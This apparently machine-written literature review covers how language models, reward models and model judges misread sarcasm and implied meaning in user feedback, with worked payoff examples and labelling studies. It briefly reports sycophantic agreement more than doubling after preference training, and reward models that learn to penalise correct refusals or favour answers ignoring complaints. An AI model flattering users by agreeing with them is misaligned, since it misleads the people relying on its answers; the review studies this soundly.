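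The opposite errors in the two studies may come partly from how the questions were worded. Arai and Ren asked which comment the speaker was "most likely" implying, which steers a model toward answers that assume a hidden message.

### Acting on an implication without being asked

Ruis and colleagues open their paper with a user who asks, "Have you seen my phone?" A version of GPT-3 answered that it had seen the phone. A helpful person who had seen it would have said where it was. The same model scored 71 per cent on the yes-or-no test, so it could often identify an implied answer when prompted to. The test doesn't measure whether a model responds to implied meaning without such a prompt, and one exchange can't show how often models fail to do so.

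Acting on an implication can also require more inferences than answering a test question about it. In another of their examples, Esther asks to use Juan's stapler, and he says, "Here's the key to my office." A model that answers "yes" has understood that she may use it. To help her find it, the model would also have to infer that the stapler is in the office and that the office is locked.

AltPrag has the same limitation, because it tests models' explanations. Preference training works directly on a model's replies and could change them without changing what the model can explain. For example, if raters reward cheerful replies, a chat model might correctly explain the sarcasm in "Great, thanks, very helpful" when asked about it, but still answer "You're welcome!" when a user says it.

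There is some indirect evidence that preference training can make models more likely to take irony literally. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO. The result concerns agreement rather than irony, but a model that agrees with users more readily may also be more likely to take their ironic thanks at face value.

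Translation comes a little closer to testing how a model uses an implied meaning, because the model has to express it in its own words. Singh and colleagues found that translation scores didn't reliably follow scores on the other tasks. Two of the largest models, Sarvam-105B and Command-A, scored 77 and 74 per cent on the multiple-choice items, but 0.66 and 0.78 on translation, where 1 is roughly a perfect score. Fluency and vocabulary also affect translation, so the gap doesn't prove that Sarvam-105B understood meanings it failed to express.

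Arai and Ren accept that researchers should ultimately judge this kind of understanding by a model's replies in conversation. Researchers could use the spreadsheet exchange for this by giving it to the same model twice, once asking what the user meant and once letting the model reply. A model that identifies the complaint and then answers "You're welcome!" has understood the user but failed to act on that understanding. Running both versions before and after preference training would show which of the two abilities the training had changed.

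## Should a learner take the feedback itself literally?

Taking feedback literally is the safer choice when a learner can't tell whether people are trying to teach it. But people convey a lot through what they choose to mention, and a learner that takes this into account can learn faster. Neither finding covers irony, and nobody seems to have measured how often systems that collect feedback from chats count sarcastic thanks as praise.

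Feedback is itself a form of communication. Suppose a user gives a thumbs down to a correct answer because it was too long. Someone who was only reporting an opinion might have given it a thumbs up, but this user is trying to teach the model to give shorter answers. A learner that takes the thumbs down literally will conclude that the answer was bad.

### Why the literal assumption is safer

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, analysed this choice as a game. A person knows the goal, a robot must infer it from the person's actions, and both receive the same payoff. "Literal" here describes actions as well as words. A literal person simply pursues the goal, while a pedagogic person acts to teach it to a literal robot. A literal robot assumes the person is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is teaching.

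In their example, the robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person takes each route half the time, but a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement. When someone takes the pavement, the literal robot therefore gets only weak evidence that the grass is forbidden, while the pedagogic robot concludes that it is.

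Write $U$ for the shared payoff, followed by one letter for the person and one for the robot, with P for pedagogic and L for literal. $U_{PL}$ is then the payoff when a pedagogic person meets a literal robot. Milli and Dragan prove that in any game of this kind:

$$U_{PP} \ge U_{PL} \ge U_{LL} \ge U_{LP}$$

The proof takes the inequalities one at a time. The pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person, so a literal robot can't do better with that person. A pedagogic person does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal person would, because pedagogic behavior is meant to teach that robot. The literal robot is by definition the best partner for a literal person, so a pedagogic robot can't do better with that person. So a robot that wrongly takes a pedagogic person to be literal does at least as well as one that wrongly takes a literal person to be pedagogic.

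To put numbers on the example, suppose the grass is allowed in 80 per cent of places, and let the payoff be the chance that the robot guesses correctly:

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic person | 80% | 100% |
| Literal person | 80% | 60% |

When the literal robot sees someone on the pavement, it compares 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for "allowed" with 0.2 for "forbidden" and still guesses "allowed". It therefore always guesses "allowed" and is right 80 per cent of the time. The pedagogic robot is wrong whenever the grass is allowed and a literal person happens to take the pavement, which is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent of the time.

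The theorem ranks the payoffs, but it doesn't show which mistake is worse. If the grass is allowed in only 70 per cent of places, the literal robot is right 70 per cent of the time with either person. The pedagogic robot is right 100 per cent of the time with a teacher and 65 per cent with a literal person. Taking a teacher to be literal now lowers accuracy by 30 points, and the opposite mistake lowers it by only 5. The pedagogic robot is therefore more accurate on average if more than one person in seven is teaching. The theorem is a good reason for caution if a developer wants to limit the worst outcome, but a developer who knows roughly how often people teach could reasonably choose the pedagogic robot.

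Milli and Dragan also tested the robots on data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles, some carrying a penalty, to reach a goal. One group earned points only for their own route, while the other knew that a learner would study their route and that they would also earn the learner's points. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with the first group than the literal robot did with the second. But with the second group, who were trying to teach, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic one. This is the reverse of what the theory predicts, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

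Part of the explanation is that people vary. The pedagogic model described only 70 per cent of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. When the researchers simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been the more accurate of the two, so people must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers hadn't identified. Giving the robot a model that predicted people's routes better didn't help. A model can predict better overall by fitting unambiguous behaviour more closely, and still get worse at predicting the ambiguous behaviour on which the robot's inference depends.

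The theorem doesn't cover sarcastic feedback, because the second step of the proof requires that the person's choice of signal not make things worse for a literal learner. Such a learner would have understood from a plain complaint about the spreadsheet that the file was broken, but it takes "Great, thanks, very helpful" to mean that the file was fine. Without that step, a sarcastic user and a literal learner can be the worst of the four pairs.

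### Learning from what people leave out

A learner that read more into people's messages did better in a game used by Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*. The learner steered a robot to collect coloured shapes without knowing the shapes' values. A teacher who could see the values sent the learner typed chat messages after each of ten rounds. The researchers first recorded 104 pairs of people playing, then paired 148 new people with artificial learners.

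The literal learner gave each message a score for how positive it was, and worked out what the message referred to. "Good job" refers to what the robot has just done, for example, while a remark about light-blue squares refers to a kind of object. The learner then looked for the values that best explained the scores:

$$\zeta \sim \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{f}^{\top}\mathbf{w},\,\sigma^2)$$

Here $\zeta$ is the score, $\mathbf{f}$ marks the features that the message refers to, and $\mathbf{w}$ holds their unknown values. The formula means that a message should sound about as positive as the features it refers to are valuable, with noise of size $\sigma$.

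The pragmatic learner added two assumptions based on Grice's maxims. If a teacher named something without praising or criticising it, as in "pink circles", the learner treated this as a recommendation. It also lowered its estimate of every feature missing from the message. These assumptions are much simpler than the recursive reasoning of the Rational Speech Act model.

With live teachers, the literal learner earned 34.7 per cent of the maximum score and the pragmatic learner 42.8 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval for the difference: 2.7 to 12.9 points). Human learners earned 44.3 per cent, though they had the advantage of seeing their score. The two assumptions helped most with messages that described objects. When the researchers replayed only those messages, the score rose from 40.6 to 58.2 per cent.

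The gain is partly due to the literal learner's inability to learn from phrases with no positive or negative word, such as "Pink circles". Sumers and colleagues also tuned the penalty for unmentioned features to this game, in which teachers had good reason to mention the most important objects first. Both learners would have scored a sarcastic "Good job" as praise.

The two studies reached different results largely because their learners had to make different assumptions. The pedagogic robot needs an accurate model of how people change their behaviour when they teach, and it draws strong conclusions from a single route. The pragmatic chat learner relies on two habits common in conversation. Its teachers also knew they were teaching, earned a bonus for the learner's score, and could correct a mistake in the next round. Pragmatic assumptions are most likely to help with this kind of deliberate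 teaching. The literal assumption is safer when people's aims are unknown and they never see what the learner concluded. Paid raters fall between these two cases, since they know their labels are for training but usually can't see the result.

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, applied the idea to preference labels. They asked each person which of two mushrooms they preferred, which had the better colour, size and so on, and which features had mattered to the choice. They treated any feature the person didn't name as irrelevant, so they could swap its values between the two mushrooms, keep the original label, and add the altered pair to the training data. If the mushrooms differ in six features and a person names only one, swapping the other five in every combination turns one label into 32.

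In simulations, reward models trained this way became accurate with fewer comparisons than models trained on ordinary preference labels, especially when only one of the six features mattered. The simulated raters named exactly the features that mattered, so the assumption about omissions was guaranteed to hold. The method also helped with people's real descriptions of the flights they wanted, and in a study in which 36 people judged mushrooms by a given scoring rule. Participants who described what mattered did not take significantly longer than those who only compared mushrooms, but 12 people per group were too few to reliably detect a moderate difference.

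The method would be harder to use with chatbot answers. Peng and colleagues point out that features of text, such as toxicity, are difficult to swap. Omissions from a rater's explanation are also harder to interpret. A rater who prefers the apology to "You're welcome!" because it "asks for the error message" may not have mentioned the user's sarcasm because it seemed obvious. If a developer concluded from this omission that the user's tone was irrelevant and copied the label to conversations with sincere thanks, the model would learn to apologise to satisfied users.

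### How systems read thanks, complaints and rephrasings

Developers can also collect feedback from ordinary conversations, in which most users aren't trying to teach anything. They usually have a language model classify each user message as a reaction to the previous answer. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, distinguish praise from four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing a request, pointing out an error without correcting it, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for something missing.

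Some behaviour can be read in opposite ways. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models used replies from software engineers to train a coding assistant. The developers counted it as approval if an engineer moved straight on to a new requirement, and as rejection if the engineer described the same requirement again. Their model judge recorded the engineer's reaction separately from whether that reaction was fair.

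Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, told their classifier not to assume that users are satisfied because they continue the topic. They worked with WildChat, a collection of conversations from a free chatbot service. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, a language model classed about 82 per cent as neutral, 17 per cent as negative and 1 per cent as positive. To train a reward model called WildReward, the researchers set aside unclear messages and sorted the rest into four levels:

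| Level | The user's reaction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects the answer | "You didn't answer my question." |
| 2 | Points out a mistake | "I asked for Python, not C++." |
| 3 | Builds on the answer with interest | "Great point! What about the dynamic case?" |
| 4 | Expresses thanks or satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it." |

The reward model estimates how likely an answer is to exceed each level. If $y$ is the level, the score is:

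$$R(x) = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

A classifier that mistakes sarcastic thanks for real thanks makes the largest possible error, scoring the feedback 4 instead of 1. Suppose users respond to a certain kind of answer only with thanks, and a fifth of those thanks are sarcastic. With correct labels, the answer should score 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4 on average. If the classifier misses the sarcasm, the answer scores 4.

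Most of the labels appear to contain useful information. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, the larger WildReward model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 69.7 per cent, compared with 62.8 for the best conventional reward model tested. But on RewardBench, the same WildReward model scored 86.0 per cent, compared with 95.1 for the best competing model. Training on messages from more users also improved results when the amount of data was held constant.

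A small number of misleading labels can still do serious damage. Users often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a harmful request, and Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 labels based on such complaints in a dataset of 186,000. Without these corrections, the smaller WildReward model's accuracy on harmful requests fell from 90.4 to 28.5 per cent because it learned to mark down refusals. The harm from sarcastic thanks would probably be less concentrated, since they can follow any kind of bad answer.

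Even sincere praise can be a poor guide. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that some users praised chatbots for complying with inappropriate requests, partly to encourage them to go further. These users were teaching, in a sense, but unlike the people in Milli and Dragan's game, who share the robot's goal, they didn't share the developer's.

### Has anyone counted sarcastic thanks?

None of these projects reports how often its classifier mistook sarcastic thanks for praise, but automatic labels for praise can be unreliable. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label every user message in 108 conversations, and only 25.8 per cent of the messages it labelled as praise were praise according to the researchers. This estimate is rough because the percentages are consistent with only 8 correct labels out of 31. An older prompt reached 70 per cent on praise but did worse overall. The researchers don't say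 whether any of the errors involved sarcasm.

Evidence from other settings suggests that a learner could mistake sarcastic feedback for sincere praise. *Creating and Characterizing a Diverse Corpus of Sarcasm in Dialogue* (2017) reports that in online debates "thanks for", as in "Thanks for missing the point", signalled sarcasm with a probability of 0.83 across 36 uses. The rate in chats is probably much lower, because people asking a chatbot for help have less reason to be sarcastic than people arguing with strangers. *Using Structured Representation and Data* (2019) reports that some of the customer-service complaints that a classifier wrongly scored as positive were sarcastic. In *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (2025), a system built to detect sarcasm took mock praise for "a truly charming publication" as sincere because nothing in the wording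 contradicted the praise.

A classifier of chats can use context as well as wording, but often that isn't enough to tell what the user meant. WildReward's classifier saw the user's previous message and the chatbot's answer, but it couldn't open an attached spreadsheet, and its instructions listed gratitude as a sign of clear satisfaction. It would probably have put "Great, thanks, very helpful" at level 4 even if the user meant it sarcastically. A later step could then have spread the error to other messages. To find more positive examples, the researchers relabelled neutral messages as positive if they closely resembled a positive message within two turns. They checked 20 cases and found the inference sound in 90 per cent, but it relies on the first label being right.

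Praise is so rare that a few mistakes could badly distort what a learner takes from it. The WildChat sample of 10,000 messages included about 100 positive ones. If 20 of those were sarcastic, a learner that took them literally would misread a fifth of the praise, though only 0.2 per cent of all messages.

What a user does before and after thanking a chatbot could be better evidence than the thanks. *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (2024), a study of frustrated users, uses a classification prompt that lists repeated requests and unfinished tasks as signs of frustration and notes that frustration needn't involve negative language. A user who thanks the chatbot and then asks for the same repair again probably wasn't satisfied. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) likewise treats a visible reaction, such as copying or liking an answer, as a proxy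 for an unobserved preference. Its model also accounts for users who don't react. To cover sarcasm, such a model would also need the probability that a user's praise means the opposite.

### What complaints add

Researchers disagree about whether feedback from chats improves models. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer requests again after users complained, either from scratch or using the complaint. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model separately on each set of answers. The model trained on answers that used the complaint scored slightly higher than the one trained on answers written from scratch on a set of short questions (6.68 against 6.53 out of 10), but lower on longer and more complex tasks (24.5 against 28.7).

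Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the problem is mainly how researchers evaluate the results. They took 1,000 real user complaints, keeping only those that should also apply to other people with the same question. Two models then revised each answer with and without seeing the complaint, and a model judge decided whether the revision had resolved it. The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, resolved 70 per cent of the cases without the feedback and 89 per cent with it, while the smaller Qwen3-8B went from 26 to 53 per cent.

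The researchers then asked the judge which of the two revisions was better, without showing it the complaint. In 215 of the larger model's cases, only the revision that used the feedback had fixed the problem. The judge preferred the fixed answer in 34 per cent of these cases and the unfixed one in 63 per cent, with a few ties. If developers turned those verdicts into preference labels, they would train a model to prefer the answer that ignored the user.

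Human review gave only weak support for the judge's decisions on these real cases. A person reviewed 65 decisions about whether a complaint had been resolved, and agreement with the judge, excluding two unfamiliar cases, was only 0.24 by Cohen's kappa. The judge's mistakes would also tend to be concentrated in the 215 cases, because those are the ones where it gave different verdicts on the two revisions. Some of the "fixed" answers may not have been fixed, so both the rise to 89 per cent and the 34 per cent figure are uncertain.

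The results on planted errors are more reliable, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer and a person's verdicts agreed well with the judge's (kappa 0.81). Feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86.3 to 95.6 per cent. In the 205 cases that only feedback fixed, the judge preferred the fixed answer 54.6 per cent of the time, so it missed nearly half of the repairs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the unaided revisions made more stylistic changes, which the judge tended to reward.

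This study could have excluded sarcastic thanks before the experiment began. The prompt for finding feedback gave "Great, thanks" as an example of praise, and the researchers discarded praise because they wanted answers that needed fixing. A classifier that recognised the sarcasm would have kept the case, but the message would have done little to help fix the answer because it doesn't say what was wrong. On the planted errors, simulated feedback that explained how to fix the answer raised success by 9 points for the larger model and 32 for the smaller one. Feedback that said only that the answer was wrong raised it by 3 and 10 points, respectively.

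## Which changes to labelling recover the intended meaning?

Asking writers what they meant is the only change that records intention directly, but it is slow, and nobody seems to have trained a reward model on the answers. Showing raters the conversation changes few labels, though it can reverse how a rater interprets a message. Extra raters make labels more consistent and model judges make them cheaper, but there is little evidence that either brings labels of irony closer to what the writer meant.

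### Asking the writer

For iSarcasm, Oprea and Magdy collected a label, an explanation and a plain rephrasing from each writer. In one sarcastic tweet, the writer asked an account, apparently a company's, whether all its drivers took a course on how to tailgate. The writer explained that the tailgating was simply bad driving, and rephrased the tweet as a request for the drivers to stop tailgating people.

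A developer could turn this record into a preference pair with the tweet as the prompt. One reply would take the tweet literally and describe the company's driver training. The other would respond to the writer's plain rephrasing by apologising and asking where the incident happened. The rephrasing shows which reply is better, so raters don't have to spot the sarcasm. The developer would also need pairs built on sincere questions about driver training, where the informative reply is preferred, so that the reward model doesn't just learn to prefer apologies.

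Rephrasings can also contain facts that the original message lacks. One writer sarcastically thanked someone for an entertaining book signing, but mentioned a large audience only in the plain rephrasing. If the preferred reply sympathised about the audience, training would reward the chat model for inventing details that happened to be true. Somebody would have to check each pair for added facts.

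Writers are also hard to recruit. Oprea and Magdy got no usable responses from one crowdsourcing platform. A second, Amazon Mechanical Turk, stopped their survey because it asked for links to personal tweets, which the platform didn't allow. Most of their data came from a third, Prolific.

Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, avoided some of these problems by having people write new replies. They asked 188 people to imagine situations involving a friend or colleague called Steve and type what they would say to him. In one, Steve gives you a watering can for your birthday although you don't own any plants, and somebody answered, "Maybe I will use it as an outside shower." People rated their own replies for sarcasm only after finishing all the situations, so the rating task couldn't prompt them to be sarcastic. Other people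 then rated the same replies. Of the 7,040 replies, the writers called 31 per cent sarcastic and the observers 34 per cent, though not necessarily the same ones.

Jang and Frassinelli trained three small language models on observers' labels and on writers' labels. The models had F-scores of 0.69 to 0.73 on the observers' labels and 0.65 to 0.68 on the writers'. Observers' labels are easier to predict, probably because observers and models both depend on cues in the text. The scores don't show which labels are better training data, because the researchers tested each model on the kind of label it had learned from. To find out which kind better teaches a model what writers mean, researchers could train one model on each and score both against the writers' labels.

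Sarcasm detectors also transferred badly between datasets. Models trained on posts from online debates scored 0.77 to 0.80 on other debate posts, but only 0.37 to 0.54 on tweets, television dialogue and the replies to Steve. Random guessing would score about 0.5, because each dataset was half sarcastic. The sarcasm in the debates was full of anger and swearing, while people mocking Steve often used words of agreement such as "yes" and "OK". These models are much smaller than current chatbots, which may transfer better. Even so, labels from people's old tweets may not be enough to teach a reward model to recognise sarcastic thanks.

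The most relevant writers to ask are the chatbot's own users. When a user replies "Great, thanks, very helpful" to advice on opening a spreadsheet, the chatbot could ask whether the file now opens. The answer would help label the reply as sincere or sarcastic. Some users would ignore the question, and annoyed users might ignore it more often.

### Showing raters the conversation

One Wikipedia editor wrote "Great argument!" in reply to a comment that included the words "you're inherently stupid". Without that comment, the reply looks like praise. *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) measured how often context affects judgements of toxicity, meaning rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion. Two groups of crowd workers judged the same 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. One group saw only the comment, and the other also saw the title of the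 discussion and the previous comment.

The two groups' verdicts differed for 13 comments, or 5.2 per cent. Nine were rated toxic only with context, and four only without it. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 27 per cent of the time, so it is weak evidence that context usually makes comments look worse. Each group also had only three raters per comment, so the groups would disagree on some comments even if they saw the same thing.

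A larger follow-up, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021), found the opposite tendency in 10,000 comments from another source. When raters saw the previous comment, the share who found a comment toxic fell for 24.3 per cent of comments and rose for 9.6 per cent. The yes-or-no label stayed the same for 94.7 per cent of comments.

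The smaller number of raters could have produced much of this fall. The ratings without context came from an earlier project with ten raters per comment, and the new ratings came from five. If one reader in ten objects to a comment, a group of ten will include an objector 65 per cent of the time, and a group of five only 41 per cent. Many low scores would therefore drop to zero even if context made no difference.

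Some changes are too large for that explanation. When raters saw one reply on its own, which accused another commenter of bigotry, 70 per cent found it toxic. None did when they could also see the comment it answered, which complained that foreigners had ruined their own country's environment and were coming to do the same again. The raters without context seem to have made the same mistake that classifiers make with counterspeech. With context, the share of raters who found "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale" toxic rose from 37 to 80 per cent.

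Raters take longer to read a conversation than a single message, and they may not bother. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed all the earlier comments, the raters tended to ignore them. The researchers then showed only the previous comment and asked raters to compare its toxicity with that of the comment they were rating, so that they had to read both. To save effort, Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict which comments context would affect. Context changed more scores among the 250 comments the model selected from about two million than among 250 random ones. A developer could similarly show the full history only for messages likely to need it, such as a short thank-you.

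Average scores can hide the benefit of context. Pavlopoulos and colleagues found no improvement when their classifiers were given the previous comment, and Jang and Frassinelli's sarcasm detectors gained only 0.01 to 0.03 from context. Xenos and colleagues found that adding the previous comment reduced the errors of Perspective, a commercial toxicity scorer, but only on comments where context had changed the raters' score by at least 20 points. Such comments are rare in a random sample.

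Raters may also need to know something about the writer. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues told some raters that a tweet was probably in African American English, or asked them to consider the writer's likely race. Those raters were significantly less likely to call such tweets offensive. Adding this context takes little effort. But the researchers didn't ask the writers what they had meant, so we can't tell whether the raters understood the tweets better or just became more reluctant to condemn them.

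### Adding more raters

In *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues*, Swanson, Lukin and colleagues (2017) tested how well using many untrained raters makes up for individual mistakes. They had 25 crowd workers judge each of 600 replies from online debates, including 400 that earlier raters' votes had left unclear. Formulas that gave more weight to reliable raters did no better than a majority vote. On the 400 unclear replies, three raters matched the final verdict about 80 per cent of the time and ten raters nearly 90 per cent. Most labels had settled by seven to ten raters. The researchers recommend starting with three raters and going up to seven if the first votes are split.

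These figures measure how quickly a crowd settles on an answer, not whether the answer is right. The final verdict on the unclear replies came from the same 25 raters, so agreement with it had to rise as more of them voted. The raters never settled on an answer for a few replies. For example, after 25 votes, 52 per cent thought "And this is a bad thing?" was sarcastic, and the researchers suggest that its writer may have meant it to be ambiguous.

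A formula from Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, separates the errors that extra raters remove from those they don't. If $k$ raters each estimate some quantity, the average squared error of their combined estimate is:

$$\text{MSE} = \mu^2 + \gamma V + \frac{1-\gamma}{k}V$$

Here $\mu$ is the raters' average error, $V$ is how much individual errors vary around that average, and $\gamma$ is how strongly those variations are correlated between raters. Only the last term shrinks as $k$ grows.

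Suppose raters score how sarcastic a message is from 0 to 1, and on average they score it 0.1 too low because they can't see that the user's file is still broken. Let $V$ be 0.04 and $\gamma$ be 0.25:

| Raters | Average squared error | Typical error (square root) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.023 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.14 |

Going from one rater to ten removes more than half of the squared error, because slips of attention and personal quirks partly cancel out. Adding another 90 raters barely helps, because they can't see the file either and underestimate the sarcasm in the same way. More raters can't reduce this shared error, $\mu$, but showing them a single screenshot of the error message could.

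### Keeping each rater's label

A majority label hides which raters disagreed, and sometimes that is what a developer most needs to know. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) gives the example "Women's studies is dumb though, stop defending your degree?" Eight people rated how offensive this was from 1 to 5. Four gave it 5, three gave it 1 and one gave it 3. The average, 3.25, is close to only one of the eight ratings. Both raters under 30 chose 5 and most of those over 50 chose 1, but eight ratings are far too few to establish a difference between generations.

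Storing each label takes little extra effort if the raters have already done the work. For sarcasm, the record is more useful if it includes what each rater could see, so that a developer can later pick out the raters who knew about the broken file.

Mehrotra and colleagues propose using a model to label everything and directing human labelling towards the groups of raters whose labels the model predicts worst. On Jang and Frassinelli's sarcasm data, black raters supplied 38 per cent more of the human labels under this method than under random selection. The error in estimating how often they found sarcasm fell only from 8.7 to 8.2 percentage points, while the average error across ethnic groups rose from 8.6 to 9.5. The method is worthwhile only when differences between groups are large, and here they were small.

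### Using a model as the rater

Labelling with models is far cheaper than labelling with people. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) compared the two for detecting hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. GPT-5.2 labelled nearly 26,000 comments for about $28, while 3,800 labels from crowd workers cost $316. The researchers trained four small classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on comments that several people had labelled. Three of the four did better with the model's labels, scoring F-scores of 0.75 to 0.77 against 0.73 to 0.74. The fourth did worse, at 0.72 against 0.74.

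Classifiers trained on a model's labels can predict the human majority better than classifiers trained on human labels. Much of this advantage came from having more model labels. With 3,800 labels from each source, only one classifier did clearly better when trained on GPT-5.2's labels. Each human training label also came from a single person, so the human labels contained individual mistakes that a majority vote would have reduced.

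The wording of the task made a large difference to how both people and models labelled comments. When the researchers asked people a single question about hostility, agreement was very low (Fleiss' kappa 0.175). When they asked separately whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed either negatively, agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49 on a similar statistic, though with different comments. GPT-5.2 flagged 30 per cent of the comments with the single question and 22 per cent with the two questions, which was almost exactly the human rate in the test set. With the single question, it apparently tended to treat any angry comment that mentioned immigration as hostile to immigrants.

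Neither human labels nor model-generated labels resolved the meaning of a sarcastic comment that Hakimi and colleagues discuss. It reads, "We take people as they are and not as they should be", followed by an emoji signalling sarcasm and the word "Leitkultur", a German term for a dominant national culture that immigrants should adopt. The writer might be mocking that idea or mocking tolerance. Classifiers trained on human labels and those trained on two models' labels all chose the reading that most human raters had rejected, with 88 to 94 per cent confidence. The raters hadn't seen the video that the comment answered, so they may not have known what the writer meant either.

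Labels produced by models can also mislead researchers who use them to test a theory. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models' labels led to a different conclusion from the human labels for about 31 per cent of the hypotheses, and small models' labels for half. The share was as low as 5 per cent for detecting humour and above 65 per cent for some tasks involving political ideology. Missed effects were more common than false discoveries. Wrong conclusions were no less common on tasks where human raters agreed closely.

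With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false discovery rate was around 10 per cent, compared with 30 to 40 per cent when researchers combined human and model labels without a statistical correction. However, a sample of 100 will miss many real effects, and these models are at least a year old. The finding still matters for testing whether a new training method reduces literal readings. If a model judge misses irony more often in one version's answers than in the other's, the comparison can be wrong even when the judge's overall accuracy is high.

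### Can a model judge tell what the writer meant?

Most tests on irony compare model judges with raters' labels, and even by that measure the results are modest. Mehrotra and colleagues took 1,000 labels from MultiPICo, the collection of irony judgements from several countries, and had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b judge the same texts. The model disagreed with individual raters on 25 to 39 per cent of the labels, depending on the group and the prompt. None of the differences between groups was statistically reliable, but some groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference.

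With the simplest prompt, gpt-oss-120b did barely better than it would have by labelling every text as not ironic. It disagreed with raters 29 to 32 per cent of the time. Men and women in the sample called between 30 and 34 per cent of the texts ironic, so labelling every text as not ironic would have produced disagreement 30 to 34 per cent of the time. No model could match every rater, because raters contradict one another.

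Describing the rater to the model doesn't reliably help. On Jang and Frassinelli's data, telling gpt-oss-120b to answer as someone with the rater's background lowered its accuracy from 70.5 to 68.3 per cent. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) reports that giving models the raters' age and gender improved irony detection in only one of four models.

Model judges may also find irony where there is none. In *Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers* (2026), models found irony in 93 per cent of texts written in a mocking style, but also in 13 per cent of formal texts and 58 per cent of texts presented like social media posts. The paper warns that the informal texts are not an irony-free control, so some of those answers may be right.

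Models do better at estimating how a group of readers would react. Amin and colleagues asked people and models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, and compared the estimates with the reactions of at least 50 members of each group. For women's reactions, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's yes-or-no labels. This is a low standard, because a few yes-or-no labels give only a rough estimate of a percentage. If 30 per cent of a group objects to a comment, the average of four members' labels will typically be wrong by about 23 percentage points. The models' estimates could still help with veiled insults, where the likely reaction of a reasonable reader matters, but they don't reveal a writer's private intention.

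The best evidence that models can recover what the writer meant comes from research on emotion. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* reports that language models came closer than human raters to writers' own emotion labels in nearly every comparison, although both fell well short. Adding the writer's demographic details to the prompt improved the models' results only slightly. Irony may be harder, because writers often say the opposite of what they feel and leave out a fact the reader needs to understand them.

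Model judges can recover a writer's emotions better than paid raters, but nobody has shown that they can do the same for irony. The iSarcasm raters' score against the writers' own labels provides a clear baseline. A fair test would give a current model and paid raters the same newly written messages with the same context, and score both only against the writers' own labels. The messages should be new because iSarcasm has been public since 2020, and a model may have seen its answers in training.

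## Which changes to training reduce literal readings?

Models interpret speakers better after training on written-out reasoning about what the speaker meant, and some models improve as much when given a prompt that summarises Grice's theory. Only the prompting study reports separate scores for irony. Other methods reduce refusals of harmless requests, but their developers tested them on requests containing alarming words, not on sarcasm.

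### A model that writes its own exercises

PragReST, a self-training method by Park and colleagues, uses one chat model to write exercises about implied meaning, answer them and mark the answers. The model first lists 1,000 everyday topics, such as healthy meal preparation. For each topic, it writes one exercise for each of six kinds of inference, including implicature, indirect requests and metaphor. Each exercise has a short scenario, a question and the correct answer.

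The same model then judges whether each exercise has one best answer that a literal reading wouldn't be enough to find. Park and colleagues subtract its probability of answering "no" from its probability of answering "yes" and keep the highest-scoring half, or 3,000 exercises.

Next, the model answers these exercises using a script with three steps: identify the literal meaning, think of something else the speaker could have said, and work out why the speaker didn't say that. In an item from PragMega, one of the test sets, Paul is late for an interview. While cleaning his shoes, he tells his wife Jane that he wants to wear his blue shirt but it is very creased. The question is what he might be trying to convey, and the options include that he is unhappy about the creases and that he wants Jane to iron the shirt.

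Following the script, a model could reason that if Paul had only wanted to grumble, he could have said the shirt creases easily. Instead he told Jane he wants to wear it, and he has no time to iron it himself. That gives her a reason to act, so he is probably asking her to iron it.

The original model also acts as the judge and checks each answer against the correct one. Park and colleagues fine-tune the model on the answers that pass, but remove the script from the input so that the model learns to make the comparison without being told to. For the larger of their two main models, 2,816 answers passed.

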